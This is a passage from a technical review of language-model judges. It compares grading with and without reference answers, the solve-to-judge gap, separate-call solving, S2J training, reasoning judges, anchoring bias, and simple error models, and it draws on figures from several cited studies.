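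The judge then accepts a correct candidate answer with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). Chen and colleagues measure how well the judge separates the two by the probability *D* that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

*D* = ½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)]

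On a question with four options, a judge that only guesses has *c* = 0.25 and *D* = 0.5, so its verdicts carry no information. If *c* is 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and *D* is 0.8. For free-form answers, *k* is so large that two independent mistakes almost never match, and the formula reduces to *D* = (1 + *c*)/2.

A correct reference replaces the judge's own answer. If the judge makes no mistakes in the comparison, *D* becomes 1 regardless of *c*. The gain on free-form questions is then (1 − *c*)/2, which is 0.05 for a judge that solves 90% of the problems and 0.45 for one that solves 10%.

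Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on what a judge can do without a reference. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge will endorse wrong answers more often than the formula assumes. Chen and colleagues also restrict the formula to questions that have a single answer and give the judge no shortcut, such as rejecting an answer for its wrong units without solving the problem.

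Sun and colleagues' published measurements allow a rough check. Pairwise accuracy, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair, is the same kind of quantity as *D*. The table applies the formula to two of their judges, treating MATH as free-form and GPQA as having four options. RRM-32B is a judge trained to reason at length before giving a verdict, and Qwen2.5-32B is a general-purpose model.

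| Judge and problems | Solves alone (%) | Upper limit without key (%) | Judging accuracy without key (%) | Judging accuracy with key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, MATH | 97.3 | 99 | 93.6 | 98.2 |
| RRM-32B, GPQA | 70.5 | 80 | 66.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 74.8 | 87 | 73.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 46.1 | 64 | 56.3 | 92.8 |

In all four cases, the judge without the key stays 5 to 14 points below the limit. The gain from the key rises from under 5 points in the first row to over 36 in the last, as the judge's ability to solve the problems falls.

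The shortfall from the limit is related to the model's assumption that a judge never misjudges a pair after solving the problem correctly. Real judges do make this mistake, as GPT-4 did with Benjamin's books. A reference can therefore help by supplying an answer the judge couldn't find, and also by keeping the judge to an answer it could have found.

RRM-32B's grading errors on GPQA were split about evenly between questions it could solve and questions it couldn't. It solved 70.5% of the questions and misjudged 24.7% of those, which makes about 17 errors per 100 questions. It made 33.6 errors per 100 in all, so the other 16 or so fell on the 29.5% it couldn't solve. Its error rate on those was about 55%, slightly worse than random guessing.

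With the key, RRM-32B made only 6.4 errors per 100 questions. Even if all of them were on questions it couldn't solve, its error rate on those questions would have dropped from 55% to 22%. The key therefore helped more on questions the judge couldn't solve, lowering its error rate by at least 33 points, compared with at most 25 points on questions it could solve. But about half of the errors it made without the key were on questions it had solved when asked directly, because there were more of these questions.

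By the same calculation, about 70% of Qwen2.5-32B's grading errors on MATH are on problems it could solve. An evaluator who gave this judge references only for the quarter of problems it could not solve would leave most of those errors in place.

Chen and colleagues also recorded judges' scores during real runs of a system that improves an AI agent's written instructions, without letting the scores affect the runs. Where a judge's competence was close to guessing, as on research mathematics, it separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. On factual questions and graduate science, its scores were informative. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge's published benchmark accuracy is an optimistic estimate of *c*, partly because the judge may have been trained on the benchmark's questions.

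### Too much credit without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, compared grading with and without a reference answer in three languages. They first tested the judge models' knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of their decisions about whether an answer was correct in some settings. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the results with human annotations and found that the changes generally agreed with them.

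The 85% is a maximum, and a changed verdict isn't necessarily a corrected one. If the figure covers all verdicts in a setting, and every change was a correction, the judge was wrong at least 85% of the time before it saw the reference. That could happen if nearly all candidate answers were wrong and the judge accepted most of them, but it would be unusual on an ordinary benchmark, where many answers are right.

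Kranti and Vajjala recommend that, before using a judge without references, evaluators have it grade a sample of answers both with and without them. If many verdicts change, the judge isn't reliable enough to grade the remaining questions without references. This check is easy to copy and takes much less work than writing references for a whole benchmark. It also tests grading directly, unlike a test of the judge's knowledge.

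### Do the strongest judges still need a reference?

If the gain depends on what a judge can't solve, it should shrink as models improve. *VerifyBench* shows some sign of this, with the gain falling from 19 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to under 14 for the largest. Results from Sun and colleagues show it more clearly. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges, including RRM-32B, gained only 3 to 5 points from being given the true answer on MATH, where they could solve 87% to 97% of the problems, but around 27 points each on GPQA, where they could solve about 71%.

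The reference improved the same judges' grading far more on one set than on the other, so a judge's general strength is a poor predictor of how well it grades without one. A 2026 frontier model would presumably gain very little from a reference on MATH, although none of these studies tested one on it.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a current frontier judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on questions it had little chance of solving. The 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and a program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. A typical question asks for the median of a property across a large group of devices. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

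Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models graded every answer under three conditions. They saw the question and answer alone, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with the computed answer. The table gives each model's kappa with the program's labels.

| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved material | With computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
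| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Without the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 graded far better than both small judges. But both small judges graded better with the computed answer than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the computed answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 11.1% to 0.1% and the share of correct answers it rejected from 30.7% to 2.3%.

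The retrieved material barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, because a judge can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers from eight short passages. On questions that compared two materials or asked about trends over several years, its kappa was at most 0.09 without the computed answer and at least 0.90 with it. Even on questions about a value from a single paper, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 35% of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and the answer being graded. Han and colleagues explain that such papers report many devices, so a wrong answer may quote a real figure that belongs to a different device.

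Errors of this kind can distort a comparison of systems. One of the six systems, which could query the database directly, had a true accuracy of 52.6%. Without the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. The two small judges did worse when given only the question and answer. Both gave first place to a system that answered from memory with no access to the literature, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. With the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked all six systems correctly.

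The near-perfect kappa of 0.982 is less surprising given that the judges only had to repeat the program's comparison. They received the computed answer and the rule for how close a response had to be, such as within 5% for a median, and the program had used both to label the responses. Judges in the other two conditions didn't have the rule, and some of their errors may have come from not knowing how much precision the question required. Han and colleagues haven't released the questions, answers or verdicts, so other researchers can't yet check how often this happened.

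## Does a judge grade better if it solves the problem first?

A judge's own solution can partly replace a reference answer, but only if the judge uses it. Models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, even when the prompt tells them to solve the problem before grading. They reject far more wrong answers when they solve the problem correctly in a separate call. Training that rewards the judge's solution as well as its verdict also helps.

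### The solve-to-judge gap

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Setting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved this problem correctly when given only the question. As a judge, it had to choose between a solution that found the point (8, 2) and a sum of 10, and one that wrongly halved the x-coordinate, giving (2, 2) and a sum of 4. It chose the second, and wrote that the point (8, 2) did not follow from the given equation.

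Sun and colleagues call this kind of failure the solve-to-judge gap, and measure it as a conditional probability:

gap = P(judges wrongly | solves correctly)

A model that solves 80 of 100 problems and misjudges 20 of those 80 has a gap of 25%. Sun and colleagues had each judge choose between one correct and one wrong answer, so a judge that chose at random would have a gap of about 50%. The table shows the gap for five of their twelve models. DeepSeek made the two "R1-Distill" models by training Qwen models on long worked reasoning from its R1 model.

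| Judge | MMLU-Pro (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7 | 33.7 | 44.5 | 37.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.1 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.5 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 29.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.8 | 6.9 | 24.5 | 16.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | 12.7 | 4.7 | 24.1 | 13.9 |

The averages range from 14.9% to 35.2% in the paper's main text, but from 13.9% to 37.3% in the detailed results in its appendix.

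For some models, the ability to solve a problem made almost no difference to how well they judged it. Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.0% of the MATH problems and judged 66.8% of the pairs correctly. It misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved, which implies an error rate of about 32% on the rest. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-32B misjudged about 25% of the problems it had solved and 32% of the others.

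The GPQA figures are harder to interpret because a model can solve a multiple-choice question by luck. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of these questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, then out of every 100 questions it knew only about 9 and guessed about 23 correctly. A judge that solved a question by luck has no knowledge to apply when grading, so one would expect a gap close to 50%. On MATH, where guessing rarely works, the gap is better evidence that judges fail to use what they know.

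Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well in the judging prompt than when they see the question alone. They publish no figures for this claim, and their example supports it only weakly, because the judge never tried to solve the problem. It went through the two solutions in turn, approving one set of steps and criticizing the other. Its prompt told it to start by comparing the responses and didn't mention solving. Some of the gap may therefore come from judges that never try to solve the problem, and an instruction to solve it first could fix that part. The rest would come from judges that try but go wrong because they can see the candidate answers.

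### Solving in the prompt or in a separate call

*Do Before You Judge* helps separate these explanations because its ordinary judging prompt already included an instruction to begin by "independently solving the user question step-by-step". The paper compares solving within this prompt with solving in a separate call, although the judge solves the problem again in the second call. The MT-bench experiment included a similar comparison, but it was too small to be conclusive.

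The study, published in *Findings of EMNLP 2025*, covers 11 judges and 21 tasks. The judges came from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families, and three mostly weaker models supplied the candidate answers. Each task had 100 questions, giving 300 answers to grade per task. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, three were sets of grade-school mathematics problems, and four came from dialogue benchmarks. On the MMLU-Pro and mathematics tasks, the judge graded one answer at a time as correct or incorrect.

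Earlier studies disagreed about whether good solvers are also good judges. The paper introducing JudgeBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges can pick the correct answer from a pair, reported a strong correlation between the two abilities, while another study found that they could diverge. Both compared average scores across whole datasets. *Do Before You Judge* also tested whether a judge was more likely to grade an answer correctly when it had solved that question.

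A simple correlation between solving a problem and grading it correctly would be misleading. If a question is easy, the judge usually solves it and the candidate answer is usually right. Judges are good at accepting right answers, so solving and grading correctly would be correlated even if the judge made no use of its solution. On MMLU-Pro, the judges called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they should have, which makes the correlation even more misleading.

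The study therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the candidate answer is right. Let G be 1 if the judge solves the question and 0 otherwise, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the candidate answer is right. If r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between solving and judging, the partial correlation is

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

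A value of 0 means that solving the question has no linear relationship with judging it correctly, after controlling for whether the candidate answer is correct. A value of 1 would mean that the two always go together.

With in-prompt solving, the relationship was weak. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 judge-dataset combinations in the main results, and it never reached 0.5. When the prompt included the judge's own earlier solution, it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33, and the average rose by about 0.35. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlations were between 0.13 and 0.29 without the earlier solution and between 0.41 and 0.59 with it.

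The largest increases came from MT-Bench Writing, a dialogue dataset where "solving" meant choosing the better of two pieces of writing and "judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen correctly. These increases are weak evidence because a judge with its own earlier choice in the prompt only had to repeat it. The results on grade-school mathematics are also weak evidence, because the best judges solved nearly every problem and left few failures to analyse. MMLU-Pro gives the most useful comparison.

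### What happens to accuracy?

A higher correlation doesn't mean that the judge makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a judge solves 60 of 100 questions and grades 75% of answers correctly whether or not it has solved the question. The correlation between solving and judging is then 0. If, with its own solution in the prompt, it grades correctly on 95% of the questions it solved and 40% of those it didn't, the correlation rises to about 0.6, but accuracy falls from 75% to 73%. A judge that follows its own solution closely will show a high correlation even if the solution often causes it to grade incorrectly.

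*Do Before You Judge* finds that judges grade much more accurately when they are given their own earlier solutions to questions they can solve. When the judges solved the problem within the grading prompt, they recognized between 46% and 75% of the wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved before. When the prompt included their earlier solution, they recognized between 78% and 97%, and most judges recognized over 90%. Even without that solution, they accepted at least 90% of the right answers to these questions, so their main weakness was missing wrong answers.

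The gain matters because both prompts told the judge to solve the problem independently. With that instruction alone, even strong models accepted many wrong answers that they had the knowledge to reject. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the study, recognized only 60% of the wrong answers it had the knowledge to reject. Supplying the earlier solution removed most of these errors, but the study doesn't show how many came from copying the candidate's mistakes and how many from failing to solve the problem properly.

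Solving the problem first made grading worse where the judge's own answer was wrong, so the overall effect depends on how many questions the judge can solve. On MMLU-Pro, judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly graded better with their own solution than without it. *Do Before You Judge* warns that this threshold will differ between datasets. It shows the overall comparison in a chart but gives no exact figures for the change in accuracy.

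Krumdick and colleagues also tested self-generated references on their finance questions and corrected MT-bench problems, with less uniform results. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa) on questions the judge had answered correctly, first with no reference and then with its own solution as the reference.

| Judge | Pairwise grading | Single grading |
|---|---|---|
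| GPT-4o | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 → 0.53 | 0.23 → 0.29 |

In pairwise grading, all five judges improved. The average gain was 0.12, a little over half the 0.22 gain from a human-written reference on the same kind of question. In single grading, three judges improved slightly and two got slightly worse, for an average gain of 0.02. The margins of error on these figures range from 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the changes could be noise.

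Pairwise grading may benefit more from solving first because every pair in this test contained one correct answer, so a judge with a correct solution only has to pick the answer that agrees with it. In single grading, a response could have a matching final answer and still fail, because the human graders rejected a response for any mistake. A human-written reference also showed the judge the graders' standard, which the judge's own solution couldn't do.

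This would also explain why single grading improved so much on MMLU-Pro. Those questions are multiple-choice, so a judge's own answer of C is easy to compare with a candidate's B. Two long answers about lease accounting are much harder to compare, even when both contain the same final figure.

### Training a judge to use its solution

Sun and colleagues tried to close the gap through training. Their method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), gives the judge a question and two candidate answers. The judge must first solve the question, then evaluate the candidates using its solution, and then choose one. Because the judge can see both candidates throughout, S2J is a form of in-prompt solving.

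S2J trains the judge with reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the judge makes 16 attempts at solving the problem and then choosing the better answer. On questions with a checkable answer, an attempt earns a reward of 0.5 if the judge's own solution is correct and another 0.5 if it chooses the correct candidate, even if its own solution was wrong.

For tasks with no true answer, such as creative writing, S2J uses an auxiliary reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. It scores the judge's own response and the two candidates, which are already labeled better and worse based on human preferences. The judge's response earns a reward of 0.5 if its score is closer to the better candidate's than to the worse one's. For example, if the better candidate scores 8 and the worse one 4, a response that scores 7 earns the reward and one that scores 5 doesn't.

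The auxiliary model can be wrong about which candidate is better. If it doesn't score the candidate people preferred above the other one, S2J gives no reward for the judge's response and rewards only the verdict. Even when the auxiliary model ranks the two candidates as people did, its score for the judge's response may still be inaccurate.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs drawn from mathematics problems, general questions with checkable answers, and human preferences. The model's average accuracy on four benchmarks for judges rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 65.5% on PPE Correctness, which contains the MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro pairs along with coding and instruction-following tasks.

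The solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, a drop of 16.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Sun and colleagues call this a reduction of "16.2%" in their summary. They also trained versions of the model with only one of the two rewards.

| Training | Accuracy on PPE Correctness (%) | Solve-to-judge gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Reward for the solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
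| Reward for the verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
| Both rewards (S2J) | 65.5 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict reduced the gap by 6.9 points, less than half as much as using both rewards. Rewarding only the solution made judging worse than it had been before training. A reward that ignores the verdict doesn't train the model to base its verdict on its solution, and it may even have trained the model to focus on solving at the expense of the comparison.

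Most of S2J's improvement may have come on problems the model could already solve, as the method intends. Before training, the model could solve about half of the problems on which Sun and colleagues measured the gap. If the share of these that it misjudged fell by 16 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by about 8 points, which is close to the 8.8-point rise on PPE Correctness. This estimate is rough because the benchmark includes other tasks and training may have changed which problems the model can solve.

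A difference in prompts also weakens the comparison with the untrained model. The ordinary prompt told the untrained model to begin by comparing the answers, while the S2J prompt told the S2J model to solve the problem first. Sun and colleagues don't report results for the untrained model with the S2J prompt, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from the new instruction. The comparison between S2J and the verdict-only version is better evidence that rewarding the solution helps.

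### What does the solving reward teach?

The solving reward may not teach the judge to work independently, because the judge can see the candidates. A judge that copies a wrong candidate's answer into its own solution loses 0.5, which should discourage the kind of copying GPT-4 did on the inequality in the MT-bench experiment. But each mathematics and general-knowledge pair used for training contained a correct answer, so a judge that recognized the correct candidate and copied it would earn the full reward without solving the problem.

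The model probably learned some of both. After training, it solved the function-graph problem before discussing the candidates, and it correctly chose 10. A harder test would use pairs in which both answers are wrong, like the two totals for Benjamin's books. A judge that copied either candidate would then get the problem wrong, and only one that worked independently could tell that both were wrong. Sun and colleagues measured the gap on benchmarks where one answer is always correct, so their results can't show whether S2J would pass this test.

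Training a judge only on questions with checkable answers may make it worse at grading everything else. When Sun and colleagues used only the mathematics problems, the gap fell to 20.9%, about the same as with the full mixture, but agreement with human preferences on a separate benchmark fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding the other questions and the human preference data raised agreement to 64.3% and left the gap almost unchanged.

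The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) first decide what type of task they have received. On reasoning tasks they solve the problem before evaluating the answers, and on others they write a list of criteria, or rubric, to grade by. *RM-R1* reports that this sorting, the initial training on high-quality reasoning, and the later reinforcement learning are all indispensable to the method. But the reinforcement learning directly rewards only the verdict, not a correct solution.

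Sun and colleagues tested an RM-R1 judge built from the same family of 7-billion-parameter models as theirs. Its average gap was 31.2%, close to the 30.4% of their own verdict-only version, but the gap differed greatly between subjects. On MATH it was 16.9%, about half the untrained model's 33.7%, while on GPQA it was 49.7%, larger than the untrained model's 44.5%. S2J reduced the gap on both, to 12.1% on MATH and 32.5% on GPQA.

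This is some evidence that rewarding the solution helps more than only requiring one. But the two judges were also trained differently. RM-R1 used about 73,000 training pairs and learned partly from the output of stronger models, while S2J used 20,000 pairs and didn't imitate a stronger model. S2J's advantage in overall judging was also small, at 72.7% against 71.3% on the four benchmarks.

The starting model also mattered. A version of RM-R1 built on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length, had a gap of 9.8% on MATH, lower than S2J's 12.1%. Its average gap was 23.6%, only slightly higher than S2J's. Sun and colleagues emphasize how far each method reduced the gap from its own starting point, which was 16.2 points for S2J and 6.6 for RM-R1. An evaluator choosing between the finished judges would see a much smaller difference.

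### Do reasoning models solve first without being told?

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, and may well solve the problem as part of it. Sun and colleagues' results on mathematics are consistent with this. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a short judging prompt with no instruction to solve the problem, and its gap on MATH was 15.3%, less than half that of Qwen2.5-7B. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model's gap was 6.9%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary model.

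The pattern doesn't hold in every subject. On GPQA, the small reasoning model's gap was 47.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary model's, and even the larger reasoning model misjudged about a quarter of the questions it had solved. Lucky guesses can explain only part of the larger model's gap. It answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and if it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 13% of its correct answers were guesses. Misjudging half of those would account for 6 or 7 points of its 24.5% gap.

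*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same models as both kinds of judge. It tests three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in four categories, with their "thinking" mode switched on and off and the content of the prompt unchanged. It also tests the non-thinking judges with a reference answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code.

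| Judge | No thinking (%) | No thinking, with reference (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.53 | 50.11 | 70.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.79 | 74.41 | 86.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.06 | 85.65 | 96.08 |

Thinking added about 20 points at every model size, more than the reference did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking used 2.45 times as much computation as a plain judgment, and reading the reference used 1.55 times as much. Taking the best of several plain judgments used three times as much computation but added less than a point, so more computation alone was evidently not enough to improve grading much.

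Some of the references may have been wrong, which could explain why this result differs from the large gains in earlier experiments. A stronger model wrote them, and Jayarao and colleagues don't report that anyone checked them. As in *VerifyBench*, the smallest judge gained nothing from a reference. Jayarao and colleagues gave references only to the non-thinking judges, so their results don't show how much a thinking judge would gain from one.

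The gains from thinking fit the idea that judges use it to solve the problem. In Jayarao and colleagues' figures, all three models gained more on reasoning than on difficult conversations, although the paper's text puts the largest gains on difficult conversations. For Qwen3-1.7B, thinking added 21 points on reasoning and 14 on difficult conversations. On easy conversations, where there is little to work out, it added about 1 point for the 4-billion-parameter model.

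They are not proof, however, because Qwen3-4B also gained nearly 19 points on difficult conversations, where the differences between answers are often subtle and there may be no single result to calculate. Thinking could help there by letting the judge examine each answer more carefully, and it could help in the same way on mathematics. Jayarao and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether a judge solves the problem first or checks the candidates line by line. A more direct test would be to read the judges' working and count how often they reach their own answer before turning to the candidates.

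Thinking also made the judges harder to influence. In one test, Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one answer. On reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B kept the same verdict 84% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. When they swapped the order of the answers on these problems, it kept the same verdict 76% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. A judge that has worked out the answer has less need to rely on such cues, although a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

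Even if reasoning judges do solve the problem first, they can see the candidate answers while they do it. It is unclear how much they would gain from solving it in a separate call. A separate solution helped in *Do Before You Judge* and in Krumdick and colleagues' study, but the judges there were ordinary models without long reasoning. Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that a reasoning judge would gain little on competition mathematics, where it already uses most of what it knows, and more on graduate-level science.

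### Keeping earlier judgments away from the judge

Separate solving hides the candidate answers from the judge instead of asking the judge to ignore them. Research on a different source of influence offers some support for this. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could see a score from an earlier evaluation, which often happens when a system revises a text several times and keeps the old scores in the prompt.

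Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of an earlier number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also received a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below the passing mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

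Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained this note. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, which reduced the share of texts that Claude accepted by 22 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowered its scores by 0.27, so long reasoning evidently doesn't prevent the effect. The note included an attempt number next to the score, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

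Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, using one of the summaries. With the ordinary prompt, the note lowered the score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when they told the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and 0.46 points when they warned it to disregard earlier scores.

The warning worked better on a set of business messages that the judge had to sort into three categories. GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% of one group of 219 messages correctly when it saw no earlier label, and 68.5% when it saw a wrong one. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% in both cases. Step-by-step analysis did not clearly help, as the wrong label still reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction in general, and describe leaving out the irrelevant information as the direct safeguard.

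The parallel with solve-first grading is only partial. None of the judges in this study had to solve a problem before grading, and a judge must eventually see the candidate answer but never needs an irrelevant score. The effect was close to zero for code reviews and 0.34 points for factual questions, so having a checkable answer doesn't always protect a judge.

The study is relevant to what an evaluator should put in each call. In separate solving, the first call should contain the question and nothing from earlier attempts to answer or grade it. Even a previous verdict such as "the answer 20 is wrong" would reveal a candidate's result. The second call has to include the candidates, but it can leave out old scores and other judges' verdicts, which could lead the judge to abandon its own correct solution.

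## What happens when the judge's own solution is wrong?

A judge that relies on its own wrong solution rejects correct answers because they don't match it, and accepts wrong answers that contain the same mistake. How often it makes either error depends on how many problems it can solve, but how often it accepts wrong answers also depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the candidate. Language models make the same mistakes as each other much more often than they would by chance, at least on multiple-choice questions.

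### A simple model of the errors

As an illustration, imagine a judge that solves each problem separately and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. Real judges also read the reasoning, so this is a simplification. The model needs three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the judge's own answer is right.
- *q* is the chance that a wrong candidate answer matches the judge's answer when the judge is also wrong.
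- *c* is the share of candidate answers that are correct.

The judge rejects a correct answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so its false negative rate is 1 − *p*. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false positive rate is (1 − *p*)*q*. Its accuracy is

accuracy = *cp* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)*q*]

Chen and colleagues use the same matching rule in their formula for judging without a reference, but they assume that all wrong answers are equally likely. (Their *c* is *p* here.) The table compares a strong judge with a weak one when 60% of the candidate answers are correct.

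| | Strong judge (*p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2) | Weak judge (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 49.6% |

The weak judge would be more accurate, at 60%, if it accepted every answer without reading it. Its verdicts also carry almost no information, because it accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. If the verdicts were used as training rewards, correct answers would receive an average reward of 0.40 and wrong answers 0.36.

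With *c* and *q* both at 0.6, the judge beats accepting everything only if it can solve more than about 52% of the problems. *Do Before You Judge* found a similar threshold of about half on MMLU-Pro, but the match is partly a coincidence, because that study compared the judge with ordinary grading rather than with accepting everything.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to solve a problem whether or not the candidate did. In practice, both tend to fail on hard problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families, where 0 would mean independence. With that correlation, the weak judge would solve about 59% of the problems the candidate got right and only 12% of the others. It would accept 59% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 54%. By assuming independence, the formula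 therefore underestimates how many correct answers this judge accepts and overestimates how many wrong ones it catches.

Pairwise grading is less forgiving. Suppose that one of two candidate answers is correct and the judge's own solution is wrong. The correct answer can't match the judge's. The wrong one matches with probability *q*, and the judge then chooses it. If neither matches, the judge has to guess, and it is right half the time. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore

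(1 − *q*)/2

This is below 50% unless *q* is zero, and it falls to 20% when *q* is 0.6. In single grading, a judge with a wrong solution can at least reject wrong answers that differ from its own. That doesn't help in pairwise grading, because the judge must still choose one of the two answers.

### How real judges use their wrong solutions

Krumdick and colleagues measured this on their finance questions and on corrected MT-bench problems. Human graders had approved between 36% and 68% of each of the five judges' own answers to the finance questions, so a judge that used its own solutions as references would often have worked from a wrong one. The prompt told the judges that the reference "is always correct".

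The table covers only questions the judge answered wrongly. It shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human graders, first with no reference and then with the judge's own solution as the reference.

| Judge | Pairwise grading | Single grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.13 → 0.23 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | −0.08 → −0.08 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.21 |
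| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.14 |

In pairwise grading, kappa fell for four judges and stayed slightly below chance for Phi 4. The margins of error range from 0.06 to 0.10, so some of the smaller drops could be noise, but no judge improved.

In single grading, kappa fell slightly for three judges and rose for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated the test with a second set of prompts, kappa rose again for both, from 0.11 to 0.21 for Llama and from 0.10 to 0.23 for Qwen, so these gains probably don't depend on the wording of one prompt. Yi 1.5 34B got slightly worse with the first set but improved with the second.

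A judge that only compared answers with its own wrong solution would have a negative kappa in both formats. It would choose the wrong answer of a pair more often than the right one, and in single grading it would accept only wrong answers. Most of the kappas in the table are positive, so these judges must be doing more than matching. They may be checking the candidate's steps or noticing mistakes that are obvious without the reference.

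The references may also have been partly right. Any mistake made a response count as wrong, so a faulty solution could still contain the correct final figure or most of the correct method. Comparing an answer with such a solution could help a judge like Qwen 2.5 7B, which could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones on these questions without a reference.

Overall results can hide how a judge does on questions it can't solve. When Phi 4 had its own solutions in single grading, its kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47 overall but barely changed on the questions it had answered correctly (0.48 to 0.47) or on the ones it had got wrong (0.03 to 0.02).

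The likely explanation is that Phi 4 became stricter on the questions it had got wrong. Other models probably got many of these wrong too, so rejecting more answers raises overall agreement even if Phi 4 can't tell which are correct. Its F1 on these questions fell from 0.32 to 0.22, as one would expect if it accepted fewer answers without choosing them any better. An evaluator who saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that Phi 4 had become better at grading hard questions.

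### The faulty MT-bench references

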